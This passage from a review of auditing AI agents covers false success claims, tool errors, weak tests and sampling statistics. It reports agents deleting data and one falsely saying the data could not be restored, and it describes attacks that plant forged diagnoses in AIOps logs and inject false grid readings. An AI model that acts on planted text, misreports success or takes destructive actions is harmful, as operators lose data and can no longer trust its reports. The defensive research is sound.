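The classifiers don't use the database either, but they do better because they were trained on runs that somebody had compared with it. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69, and the simplest version needed 100 checked examples of each kind from the new domain to get back to 0.83. So a company needs some independent checks before using such a classifier, just as it would to correct an AI judge's error rate. If developers trained an agent to avoid the classifier's warnings, the agent could learn different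 wording without becoming more truthful.

### Wrong values in the agent's history

An agent can also start from a wrong tool result. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents tools that returned a wrong value in about 15% of calls, chosen at random. Five open models worked on arithmetic problems with a calculator and on chemistry problems with the same calculator and a database of molecular energies.

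On the arithmetic problems, the models used the calculator's wrong result in 11% of the cases where the record showed which value they used. They often replaced the wrong result with the right one without comment. On the chemistry problems, they used a wrong calculator result in 63% of cases and a wrong database value in 97% (681 of 702). They repeated a faulty lookup only twice in 718 opportunities. The two tasks also differed in the numbers involved and in the kind of error the calculator made, so the comparison is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

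Adeniji and colleagues call the lack of checking a structural limit, because a model has nothing to compare an unfamiliar energy with. But the models could have checked a value by repeating the lookup, and they almost never did. The tools corrupted each call independently, so a repeated lookup would have returned the right value about 85% of the time. A real database with a wrong entry would return the same error every time, so the agent would need a second source.

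Once a wrong value is in an agent's history, later steps build on it. When a history grows too long for a model to handle well, the surrounding software shortens it, repairs failed steps or hands a summary to another agent. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing mistakes at that point helps. They stopped agents in the middle of a task, edited the history, and let another model continue from exactly the same state.

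In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The team took 319 points where an agent had already entered a wrong value and kept those values in the grid. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then continued from four versions of the history. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that ended up correct.

| What the history contained | Squares correct |
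|---|---|
| The error, unedited | 50% |
| The error, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error, plus a note that identified it and gave the right value | 66% |
| The right value, as if the agent had entered it | 44% |

Rewriting the history to look clean did more harm than leaving it alone, even though the right value appeared in both of the last two versions. A model has little reason to return to a square that the history marks as finished, but that can't be the whole explanation, because other squares accounted for more of the loss than the rewritten one did.

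In the second experiment, the team stopped AppWorld agents just after they had changed a database. The team varied whether the tool's message reported success or failure, and whether the change was really in the database. The table gives the share of whole tasks the two models went on to complete across 1,040 runs.

| Tool's message | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
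|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

True messages helped and false ones hurt, whether they reported success or failure. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often made the change again. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, it added a second one in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. In a shop, that could mean a duplicate order. For at least six of the eight models the team eventually tested, the effect of the message depended on the state of the database in the expected direction. Part of the effect may come from wording, since only the failure message included an explicit statement about whether data had changed.

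The researchers created these mismatches, so the results don't show how common they are. In their unedited AppWorld runs, all 72 changes that the tool had reported as successful were in the database. But in 393 of the 1,074 runs where agents declared the grid task finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed. The tool had stored what the agent sent, so its confirmation was accurate and a read-after-write check would have found no fault. Such a check can establish that a change took place, but finding out whether it was the right change requires comparing it with the task.

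### Passing tests as a signal of working code

Programmers make that comparison with tests, small programs that run the code and check its output. A coding agent usually treats passing tests as proof that it has finished, but they show only that the code does what the tests check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to documented behaviour in 100 software tasks, such as scoring an answer by similar meaning when the documents called for an exact match. The existing tests passed before and after every change, while a new test written for each change failed. The team kept only changes that the existing tests missed, so the 500 cases show that such gaps exist but don't measure how often agents make changes that tests miss.

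The team then asked eight language models to find the changes by comparing the code with the documents. Their scores for understanding what had changed ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. To help the models, the researchers wrote a program that groups related evidence and links each piece to its source, so that a reviewing model reads what the code or the agent did alongside what the user asked for. With this program, all eight models' scores for locating the changed code rose by 0.05 to 0.23, but their scores for understanding the changes rose by less than 0.05. The gain in location is the more reliable result, because a program measured it by comparing lines of code, while AI judges graded understanding.

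Sun and colleagues also used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The reviewing models saw only what came before the objection. With the organised evidence, they picked out at least one relevant piece in 37% to 61% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 55% without it. Users' objections are a useful independent check because they can concern things no test covers, such as whether the agent should have deleted saved data. But they exist only for problems that users noticed, so these sessions are themselves a selective record. In a fuller check, a project's maintainers would review randomly chosen changes without being told the test results.

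In one of the team's case studies, an agent's checks of its connection to an outside service passed even though the checks used a stored reply and never contacted the service. A read-after-write check can also pass wrongly if it reads a saved copy.

An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules. Advani cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark scored as successes.

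### Which steps to check

Checking every step takes time and adds to the agent's history. Let *p* be the probability that a step has silently failed, *L* the loss if nobody notices, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the failure. The check is worth making when

*pL* > *c*.

If one step in 200 fails silently and a check takes two seconds, checking saves time on average whenever an unnoticed failure would waste more than 400 seconds. By this rule, an agent should check before it deletes a week's work but need not check the name of a temporary file.

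Gupta's case shows that a policy of checking only irreversible steps can easily fail. The command that failed was `mkdir`, which is harmless, and the commands that destroyed the files were moves, which look reversible. *L* for a step therefore has to include the damage that later steps can do if they rely on it. Before any step that could destroy something, the agent should read the state that the step depends on, because reading a file after overwriting it is too late. In Gupta's case, the agent should have checked that the destination existed before moving the first file. The program that runs the agent can do these checks automatically, so the model doesn't have to initiate them.

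Another safeguard is to have the agent ask a person for permission. Fortune (2026) reports that users can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ask before it takes certain actions, but that some coders let it decide more on its own to save time. Asking permission might not have saved Gupta's files either, because the move commands matched the plan the agent had proposed, and someone reading them could not have seen that the folder was missing.

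Making more steps reversible reduces *L* directly. Vanlightly recommends backups, saved versions and logs that record each operation before it happens. He also argues that people or separate systems may have to handle recovery, because an agent that has lost track of the real state can't be trusted to repair it. In another incident that July, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, and told him it couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

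Deleting files is often hard to undo. A reply in the forum thread *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* explains that misplaced quotation marks can make a Windows delete command apply to a whole drive, and that the command bypasses the Recycle Bin. In July 2026, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity described a similar loss in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG*. The agent could first print the exact path the command will delete, or move the files to a holding folder instead.

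Another approach is to check the steps that seem most likely to be wrong, but the agent's own confidence is a poor guide to which these are. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) found that one agent's stated confidence in its solutions to hard coding problems had an AUROC of only 0.60. Asking the same agent several times didn't help much either, because two of the agents studied repeated the same call about 95% of the time. As with the thermostat, repeating a measurement does little to reveal a consistent error.

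Zhao and colleagues therefore asked a second model whether each solution was correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a score. On the same coding problems, these scores reached 0.83. In other tests, accepting only the better-scoring half of an agent's calls and sending the rest to a person raised accuracy among the accepted calls by 5 to 30 percentage points. But the method failed on tau2-bench. It can score only calls that the agent makes, and most errors on that benchmark are things the agent left out, such as promising a refund and never requesting it.

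Reading the database once at the end of the task would catch that omission. In Advani's airline and retail runs, about 12% of success claims were false. At that rate, a final check is worth running whenever an unnoticed failure costs more than about eight times as much as the check.

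## When someone else manipulates the signals

A heater that warms its own thermostat's sensor causes an accidental error. A tenant who wants a hotter room can cause one deliberately by holding an ice pack against the sensor. The tenant chooses the size of the error and applies it to the one device that controls the boiler. If the owner compares two sensors on the same shelf, the tenant can chill both equally so that their readings still agree.

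A detector's average success rate means less when someone is trying to defeat it. Suppose a test catches 95% of accidental faults. An attacker who learns which faults it misses can cause only those, and the test will catch none of them. An attacker without this knowledge can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and failures have no consequences, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. Everitt and colleagues' worst-case results suit this situation well, though they may seem too pessimistic for a broken sensor.

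### Readings that fit the model of the grid

A power grid's control centre works out the state of the grid from meter readings. The state is mainly the set of voltage angles at the grid's junctions, and the differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line. Because meters sometimes fail, grids have more of them than the calculation needs, and a computer checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can get past this check completely, a result they first presented in 2009.

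Let *x* be the true state, *z* the list of readings and *e* the meters' small errors. The matrix *H* describes the grid's layout and gives the readings that any state would produce. In the simplified model that the team studied,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

The computer finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings and calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, the part of the readings that this state doesn't account for. It raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

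Now suppose an attacker picks a false change in the state, *c*, and adds *Hc* to the readings. They become *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*, exactly what the meters would show if the state really were *x* + *c*. The estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

This is the old residual, so readings that passed the test before will pass it again, however large *c* is.

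In a simplified version, meter A reads 5 at one end of a line, meter B reads 3 at the other, and meter C reads the difference, 2. Changing A to 8 triggers the alarm, because 8 − 3 is not 2. Changing C to 5 as well makes the three readings consistent again, so the control centre accepts a false value.

Liu and colleagues simulated such attacks on five standard test grids. Altering four meters was enough to produce some undetected error in every grid, including the largest, which has 1,122 meters. So few were needed because each junction connects to only a few others, and few readings depend on its state. Falsifying one particular value without disturbing the rest typically required altering about ten meters.

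Real attacks would be harder. The attacker has to know *H*, which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. *H* also changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and an out-of-date version would usually leave a mismatch. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The simplified model is also less accurate for large grids, which may limit the damage.

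The algebra also suggests a defence. In the toy grid, if the attacker can't alter A or B, any change to C creates a mismatch. In any grid, protecting a set of meters that determines the whole state prevents every undetectable change, because any nonzero *c* would have to alter at least one protected meter. The set needs at least as many meters as there are unknown values, which is about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the largest test grid. According to Liu and colleagues, other researchers had by 2010 calculated how many meters a grid needs to protect, and had proposed comparing the estimated state with prior knowledge of which states are likely. That comparison could catch false data showing a town's demand doubling in a minute, but it would probably miss a small or gradual falsehood.

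### Logs that outsiders can write in

Companies have begun to use AI agents to keep websites and other computer systems running, a practice called AIOps. The agents read *telemetry* (the logs, performance figures and request histories a system records about its own operation) and then recommend or carry out repairs. Outsiders write part of this record. If a visitor's request fails, for example, the error log may include text the visitor sent.

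Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested what an attacker could do with this access. They ran three realistic, fault-free applications, caused enough errors to trigger an agent, and planted text that gave a false cause and a harmful repair. The agents chose the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. The rate was 96% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1.

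Blunt commands, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, never worked, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack. In about half of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. The planted explanations succeeded because they looked like evidence about the fault the agent was investigating. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in other kinds of agent. Against the best defences, planted instructions worked at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data worked up to 50%.

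Human approval may not be enough to stop such attacks, because the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which made it more convincing to a reviewer.

Pasquini and colleagues then built a defence that removes outsiders' words from the telemetry. Before the agent starts work, the defender sends harmless marker text through the application and records where it appears in the telemetry. A filter then replaces any text in those places with a neutral label such as "User#12". When the team repeated its attacks, none succeeded. The agent also lost little useful information. On 12 ordinary repair tasks, each run three times, it succeeded 18 times without the filter and 17 times with it.

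The filter protects only the places the defender found beforehand, and it can't help if the attacker has corrupted one of the agent's tools. It also doesn't change the error counts. An attacker who sends thousands of bad requests causes a real rise in errors, and the agent may still misjudge the reason.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often eight models ran commands planted in cloud-computing logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on security logs in which the intruder's entries included text meant to hide the intrusion.

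| Study | Attacker's aim | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | A harmful repair | 90% | 0%, after replacing outsiders' text |
| Shah | Running a planted command | 0% to 86%, depending on the model | 0% to 30%, after telling the agent not to make repairs |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Hiding or playing down an intrusion | 27% on average | 12% on average, with answers restricted to fixed forms |

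The model was more vulnerable when summarising logs than the averages in the last row suggest. In that task, the most effective kind of planted text worked 96% of the time with no defence and 38% of the time with restricted answers. A summary can mislead by leaving the intrusion out, so a monitor that looks only for the word "benign" would miss most of these failures.

Shah's results varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B ran them in 86% of trials. But Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so some of its failures probably reflect a general tendency to act on whatever a log contains. Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the planted text in 80% of trials and still ran the planted command in 9%.

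### Accounts that act together

Recommender systems are designed to respond to clicks from anyone with an account, so a group that controls many accounts can make an item look popular. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated such campaigns in *CoSimRec* and measured exposure and engagement separately. Exposure is the promoted items' share of places in ordinary users' recommendation lists, and engagement is their share of those users' clicks, likes, comments and shares. Neither measure counts the activity of the coordinated accounts.

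Each main simulation ran for 30 rounds of recommendation, with 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of which were promoted. The team compared every campaign with an otherwise identical run that had no campaign. The table shows how many percentage points the more intensive type of campaign added to exposure.

| Source of the data | Random recommendations | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, taste and other signals |
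|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

Random recommendations ignore clicks, so the campaign had no signal to manipulate. In the music data, ranking by popularity gave the campaign almost half of the places in ordinary users' lists. Other algorithms were harder to manipulate. With LightGCN on film data, fake profiles had essentially no effect at injection rates up to 15% and added about 3.5 points at 25%.

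Li and colleagues treat exposure as the main result because they can count it from the lists, whereas engagement depends on how they programmed the simulated people to respond. They also tested a response model fitted to real news clicks, although it predicted those clicks only slightly better than chance. With this model, the campaign's effect on exposure in the news data rose from 8.5 to 10.2 points, so the finding does not seem to depend on the invented responses. The study does not show that anyone was persuaded, or how common such campaigns are on real platforms.

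Deleting the fake accounts behind a manipulation campaign does not fully repair a platform's data. Once the campaign has gained exposure for its items, some real people click on them, and those clicks enter the data for the next round. The clicks would not have happened without the campaign, but they remain after the fake accounts are gone, and the ordinary feedback loop can then keep promoting the same items.

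Li and colleagues tested several defences against manipulation. Lowering the rank of items whose activity came from accounts acting together reduced the promoted items' exposure in all six settings where ranking responded to popularity. Making lists more varied often had no effect on exposure or increased it, because it could remove the promoted items' competitors. Penalising items with low credibility removed over 98% of the exposure in several cases, but the simulation supplied the information about which items were suspect. The penalty for acting together also relied on error-free detection. Real platforms have neither that information nor error-free detection, and fans, protesters and people responding to an emergency also act together.

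### Three sensors with one weakness

Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence when they can share a fault, as with the vault's three cameras, and an attacker can cause such a fault on purpose even if it has never happened by accident. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of exploiting any given weakness. If three sensors have separate weaknesses, and the attacker's chances against each are independent, the chance of falsifying all three is 1 in 1,000. If the three share one weakness, the chance is 10%, so the second and third sensors add no protection against that attack.

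Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can defeat a majority vote even when only two of the three sensors share a weakness. The probability of a false majority is then 10%, compared with 2.8% when all three weaknesses are separate. Requiring all three sensors to agree protects better against false readings, but it makes the system easier to stop. With separate weaknesses, an attacker has a 27% chance of falsifying at least one sensor and so breaking the agreement. The designer therefore also has to decide what the system should do when its sensors disagree.

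Detectors can share a weakness too. Liu and colleagues found that the existing methods for catching bad grid readings all used the same residual test, so running several would not have stopped the attack. Shah checked 32 malicious log entries with filters from Microsoft, Google and an open-source project. Google's caught none and the other two caught one each, so at least 30 got past all three. The filters recognised the same text without the surrounding log format, which suggests that the format was their common weakness. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) warns of a similar failure when several AI agents check one another's work but share a false assumption.

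### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | What it makes harder | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with separate causes of failure | Falsifying every signal at once | An unnoticed shared weakness |
| Records of where data came from | Altering or deleting stored records | A false statement from a genuine source |
| Protected sensors | Changing the readings that matter most | Attacks by insiders, or a badly chosen set |
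| Limits on what a signal can trigger | Turning a false belief into serious damage | Harm from actions that the limits allow |

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system in which each program signs its records and each batch contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later changes break the chain. The system detected all 500 alterations that the researchers made to stored data. But a signature shows only who produced a record. A genuine web server will sign an accurate record of a visitor's false claim, and an attacker who controls the server can sign anything. He and Yu address the first problem by storing free text separately from the facts that the agent reads, but their guarantee does not cover the second.

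Knowing the source also allows simple statistical checks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the number of events that programs send with the number that arrive, and checking whether a single source accounts for most of the reports behind a figure. The second check works against one very active account but not against a thousand accounts that each click once. Detecting those requires evidence that they act together.

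Protecting sensors gives the strongest guarantee of the four when a model like *z* = *Hx* + *e* shows exactly which sensors to protect, but no such model exists for a website's logs or a viewer's tastes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, recommends checking each claim in the telemetry against an independent measurement, such as testing whether a page fails to load before repairing it. The survey also notes that much of the evidence on such attacks comes from agents that do other kinds of work.

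Limits on an agent's actions still help after an attack has fooled it. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes security agents that can only submit reports, while a separate program carries out the actions they request only if those actions are on an approved list. Shah recommends giving agents no more access than they need and requiring a person's approval for any change. Operators can also try a repair on a small part of the system first and keep a way to reverse it. These limits reduce the possible damage, but they don't make the agent's conclusions more accurate, and they also slow down good repairs. They make the most sense for actions such as installing software, where one mistake could give an attacker control of the system.

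As with sensors, combining defences multiplies their protection only if they fail independently. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes testing this directly by switching off the layers above each defence and seeing whether it can stop the harm alone, but leaves the experiment to future work.

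## How to design a ground-truth audit

An operator who has protected an agent's signals still doesn't know how often the agent is wrong. To find out, the operator has to compare a sample of cases with the facts, and the choice of sample determines what the comparison can reveal.

Checking only the invoices an AI agent flags as overcharges can't show what share of all overcharges it catches. Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 supplier invoices a year and flags 2,000. Staff check all 2,000 and find that 1,400 of the flags, or 70%, are right. With that same result, the agent could be catching every overcharge, if the other 98,000 invoices contain none, or only 6.5% of them, if those invoices contain 20,000.

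### The fact and its measurement

The company first has to decide what counts as an overcharge, for example any invoice that bills at least $10 more than the contract price of the goods delivered. It should set this rule before anyone sees results, because auditors who decide borderline cases afterwards can push the error rate in either direction.

The audit then needs a measurement that the agent's decisions don't affect. Contracts and delivery records are better evidence than credit notes because they exist whether or not the agent flagged the invoice. Suppliers issue credit notes when they refund an overcharge, usually after a complaint, and the company complains only about invoices that the agent flagged. Credit notes are easy to count, but judging the agent by them would make it seem to catch nearly every overcharge.

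### Sampling the ignored cases

A computer now picks 1,000 of the 98,000 ignored invoices at random, and auditors compare each with its contract and delivery record. They find 10 overcharges.

| | Flagged | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Checked | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Overcharges found | 1,400 | 10 | 1,410 |
| Invoices that each checked one stands for | 1 | 98 | |
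| Estimated overcharges | 1,400 | 980 | 2,380 |

The agent therefore missed about 980 overcharges and caught 1,400 of about 2,380, a detection rate of about 59%. This estimate needs a range because the sample contained only ten overcharges. A sample of 1,000 would contain ten or more only 2.5% of the time if 0.48% of the ignored invoices were overcharges, and ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time if 1.83% were. These limits give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 470 to 1,790 missed overcharges, or a detection rate between 44% and 75%.

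The director can't quite say from this evidence that the agent catches most overcharges. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. If the auditors checked 4,000 ignored invoices and found 40 overcharges, the detection rate would lie between about 51% and 67%, and the director could then say that the agent catches most of them.

The auditors should not know which invoices the agent flagged. Suppose they overlook one overcharge in five. If they do so equally among flagged and unflagged invoices, the true totals are 1,750 caught and 1,225 missed, and the detection rate is still 59% because both totals rise by the same proportion. If they read flagged invoices carefully and overlook overcharges only among unflagged ones, the true totals are 1,400 caught and 1,225 missed. The true detection rate is then 53%, but the audit would still show 59%.

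### Weighting by the chance of selection

Of the 3,000 invoices checked, 47% were overcharges, but the estimate for all invoices is 2.4%. The difference arises because every flagged invoice entered the audit and only one in 98 of the others did. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, introduced the standard correction. Let *yₖ* be 1 if invoice *k* is an overcharge and 0 if it isn't, and let *πₖ* be its inclusion probability. The estimated total is

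Σ *yₖ*/*πₖ*,

summed over the invoices in the sample. Each overcharge has a probability *πₖ* of entering the sample and counts 1/*πₖ* times if it does, so on average it counts exactly once.

Weighting each checked invoice by the number it represents lets auditors check a larger share of the suspicious cases without biasing the estimate. Suppose a second AI model scores the 98,000 ignored invoices and puts 20,000 in a higher-risk group. The auditors check 500 invoices from each group and find 20 overcharges in the higher-risk group and one in the other. Each checked invoice represents 40 in the higher-risk group and 156 in the other, so the estimated total is 20 × 40 + 1 × 156, or 956 overcharges. Without the weights, 21 overcharges in 1,000 checks would give an estimate of 2,058, more than twice as high. If the groups really contain 800 and 180 overcharges, these 1,000 checks give an estimate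 as precise as about 1,600 checks spread evenly over all the ignored invoices.

The score can help auditors choose cases, but it can't replace checking them against ground truth, because the score is also a signal. Zhao and colleagues found that asking a second model whether an agent's call was correct exposed calls that were wrong as a whole, but not wrong values inside otherwise sensible calls. Auditors who check only low-scoring calls could miss that second kind of error every time.

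The method also fails if some cases have no chance of selection. Suppose the company pays another 5,000 invoices on paper, which neither the agent nor the auditors see. If 10% of them are overcharges, the true detection rate is 49% instead of 59%, and no weight can correct the estimate because the sample contains no paper invoices. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, give the example of a web survey, which cannot reach households without internet access. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) points out that assuming the missing cases resemble the recorded ones rests on belief, not evidence. The same applies to assumptions about a lender's refused applicants or areas that no patrol visits.

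Very small probabilities cause a milder problem. If an invoice with a 1-in-10,000 chance of selection is drawn and is an overcharge, it adds 10,000 to the estimated number of overcharges. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) proposes applying a threshold to the smallest probabilities, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier. An auditor who controls the draw can avoid this tradeoff by giving every case a reasonable minimum chance of selection from the start.

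### When the checks find no errors

Suppose the auditors had found no overcharges in their 1,000 checks. The estimated rate would be zero, but the agent could still be missing some. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. With 1,000 clean checks, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, or about 290 missed overcharges.

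If a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported series of more than 30 patients without a single complication. A surgeon with 50 such operations can rule out only complication rates above about 6%. By the same rule, to show that an agent deletes the wrong file less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no wrong deletions.

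The result is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. Suppose a task has ten steps and auditors check each step 300 times without finding an error. The limit for each step is 1%, and adding the ten limits gives 10% for the whole task. But ten steps that each failed 1% of the time would almost certainly have produced some errors in 3,000 checks. The correct limit for their combined failure rate is still about 1%.

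### Large records that nobody drew at random

A company with half a million customer ratings may see little point in a random sample of 400. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows how to compare the two. Let *f* be the share of the population in the records, *σ* the standard deviation of the outcome in the whole population, and *ρ* the correlation between having the outcome and being in the records. Then

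average in the records − true average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

This identity is exact however the records came about, provided the recorded values are correct. Suppose a service has a million customers, half of them satisfied. Satisfied customers leave a rating 52.5% of the time and the others 47.5% of the time. The records then cover half of all customers, *ρ* is 0.05 and *σ* is 0.5, so the error is 0.05 × 1 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, and the ratings show 52.5% satisfaction. The usual formula for random samples would give a margin of error of 0.14 points, far too small to include the true figure of 50%.

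The squared error of a random sample of size *n* averages about *σ*²/*n*. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's expression gives the size of random sample that would do equally well:

*n* = *f*/((1 − *f*)*ρ*²).

For the ratings this is 1/0.0025, or 400. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so if there were a billion customers, records of half of them would be worth no more. When *f* is small, even smaller correlations greatly reduce what the records are worth. Meng used a survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to the survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would again be worth a random sample of about 400.

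Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the records alone, because they leave out everyone who wasn't recorded. The calculation also requires the true average from another source, which Meng had after the election. Later comparisons with known results show the same pattern. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a 2024 US election poll's estimates of Trump's vote were off by more than ten standard deviations in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, while its estimates for small states such as Vermont were within the usual range. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a 2021 vaccination survey in India that typically had 25,000 respondents was less accurate than one with 2,700.

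*ρ* covers only selection. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of large surveys, objects that it leaves out other survey errors and can't show whether a survey is good enough for following a trend. The objection is fair, because if satisfied customers are always equally over-represented, the ratings may still show correctly that satisfaction fell in March. But they are a poor guide to the level of satisfaction, which an audit usually has to establish.

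### Correcting an AI judge

Human checks are slow, so a company may rely on an AI judge for most of an agent's runs. Suppose the judge approves 90% of 10,000 runs. People then check 300 other runs, drawn at random from the same work. The judge approves 270 of these, but the people find that only 210 succeeded. The judge therefore overstates success by 60/300, or 20 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 runs is 70%.

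This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write it as

estimate = average of *f* over the *N* judged cases − average of (*f* − *Y*) over the *n* checked cases,

where *f* is the judge's verdict and *Y* is the truth. The 95% interval extends on each side by

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*).

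The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. In this example, the 300 human checks alone would also have given 70%, because the judge happened to approve the same share of runs in both groups. If it had approved 88% of the 10,000, the corrected estimate would have been 68%. The judge mainly helps by narrowing the interval, which it does only if its verdicts are closely enough related to the truth.

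| The judge's errors in the 300 checked runs | Human checks alone | With the judge | With the judge, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 60 failed runs and rejects no successful ones | ±5.2 points | ±4.6 | ±4.5 |
| Approves 75 failed runs and rejects 15 successful ones | ±5.2 points | ±5.8 | ±5.1 |

Both judges approve 270 runs when 210 succeeded, but the second makes errors in both directions, and its verdicts add more noise than information. The last column uses a later version of the method, which gives the verdicts whatever weight between none and full makes the interval narrowest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for this version and shows that, for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, no method can be more precise without further assumptions. Even the better judge here saves only about 90 human checks, since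 390 checks alone would give ±4.5 points.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the basic formula of prediction-powered inference (PPI) is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, a connection that Angelopoulos and colleagues also note. Mozer's more practical point is that a company comparing agents has to estimate a separate correction for each one. Suppose two agents succeed in 65% and 75% of runs, but the judge approves 90% of each agent's runs. The judge overstates the first agent's success rate by 25 points and the second's by 15. If the company subtracts the average error of 20 points from each, both agents come out at 70% and the real difference disappears. More human checks would not help, because they would only measure the average error more precisely.

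Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the common method of estimating a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every model's results can reverse a result. The correction formula divides by *J*, the share of right answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. If *J* is 0.2, a 2-point error in the assumed rates becomes a 10-point error in the estimate. In a test on biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's, and a shared correction made the better model look clearly worse.

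An LLM judge's scores need statistical correction even when they agree closely with human ratings. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), testing for differences directly on judges' scores produced too many false positives. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software applies prediction-powered corrections to common statistical tests and doesn't report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

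### Choosing checks as the audit proceeds

An auditor who watches results come in will be tempted to stop when they look good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the auditor looks once, but if the auditor looks at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses it is about 19%.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) constructed confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Their method is more likely to send a case to a person when AI judges' verdicts and past audits leave the human answer uncertain, but every case has at least a set minimum chance of a human check. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. The method needed about 870 human labels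 to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, while the strongest existing method needed about 1,100.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to ranking models. It uses a judge to narrow the range of possible ranks for each model, and weights each human vote by the chance that the system would have asked for that comparison. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) lists versions that combine several models' predictions and versions for audits with few labels. All of these methods still need people to check some cases drawn with known probabilities.

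### Comparing two separate searches

Sometimes nobody can list all the cases, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. Biologists who count fish in a lake have this problem. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. If the first search finds *n*₁ cases, the second finds *n*₂ and they share *m*, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

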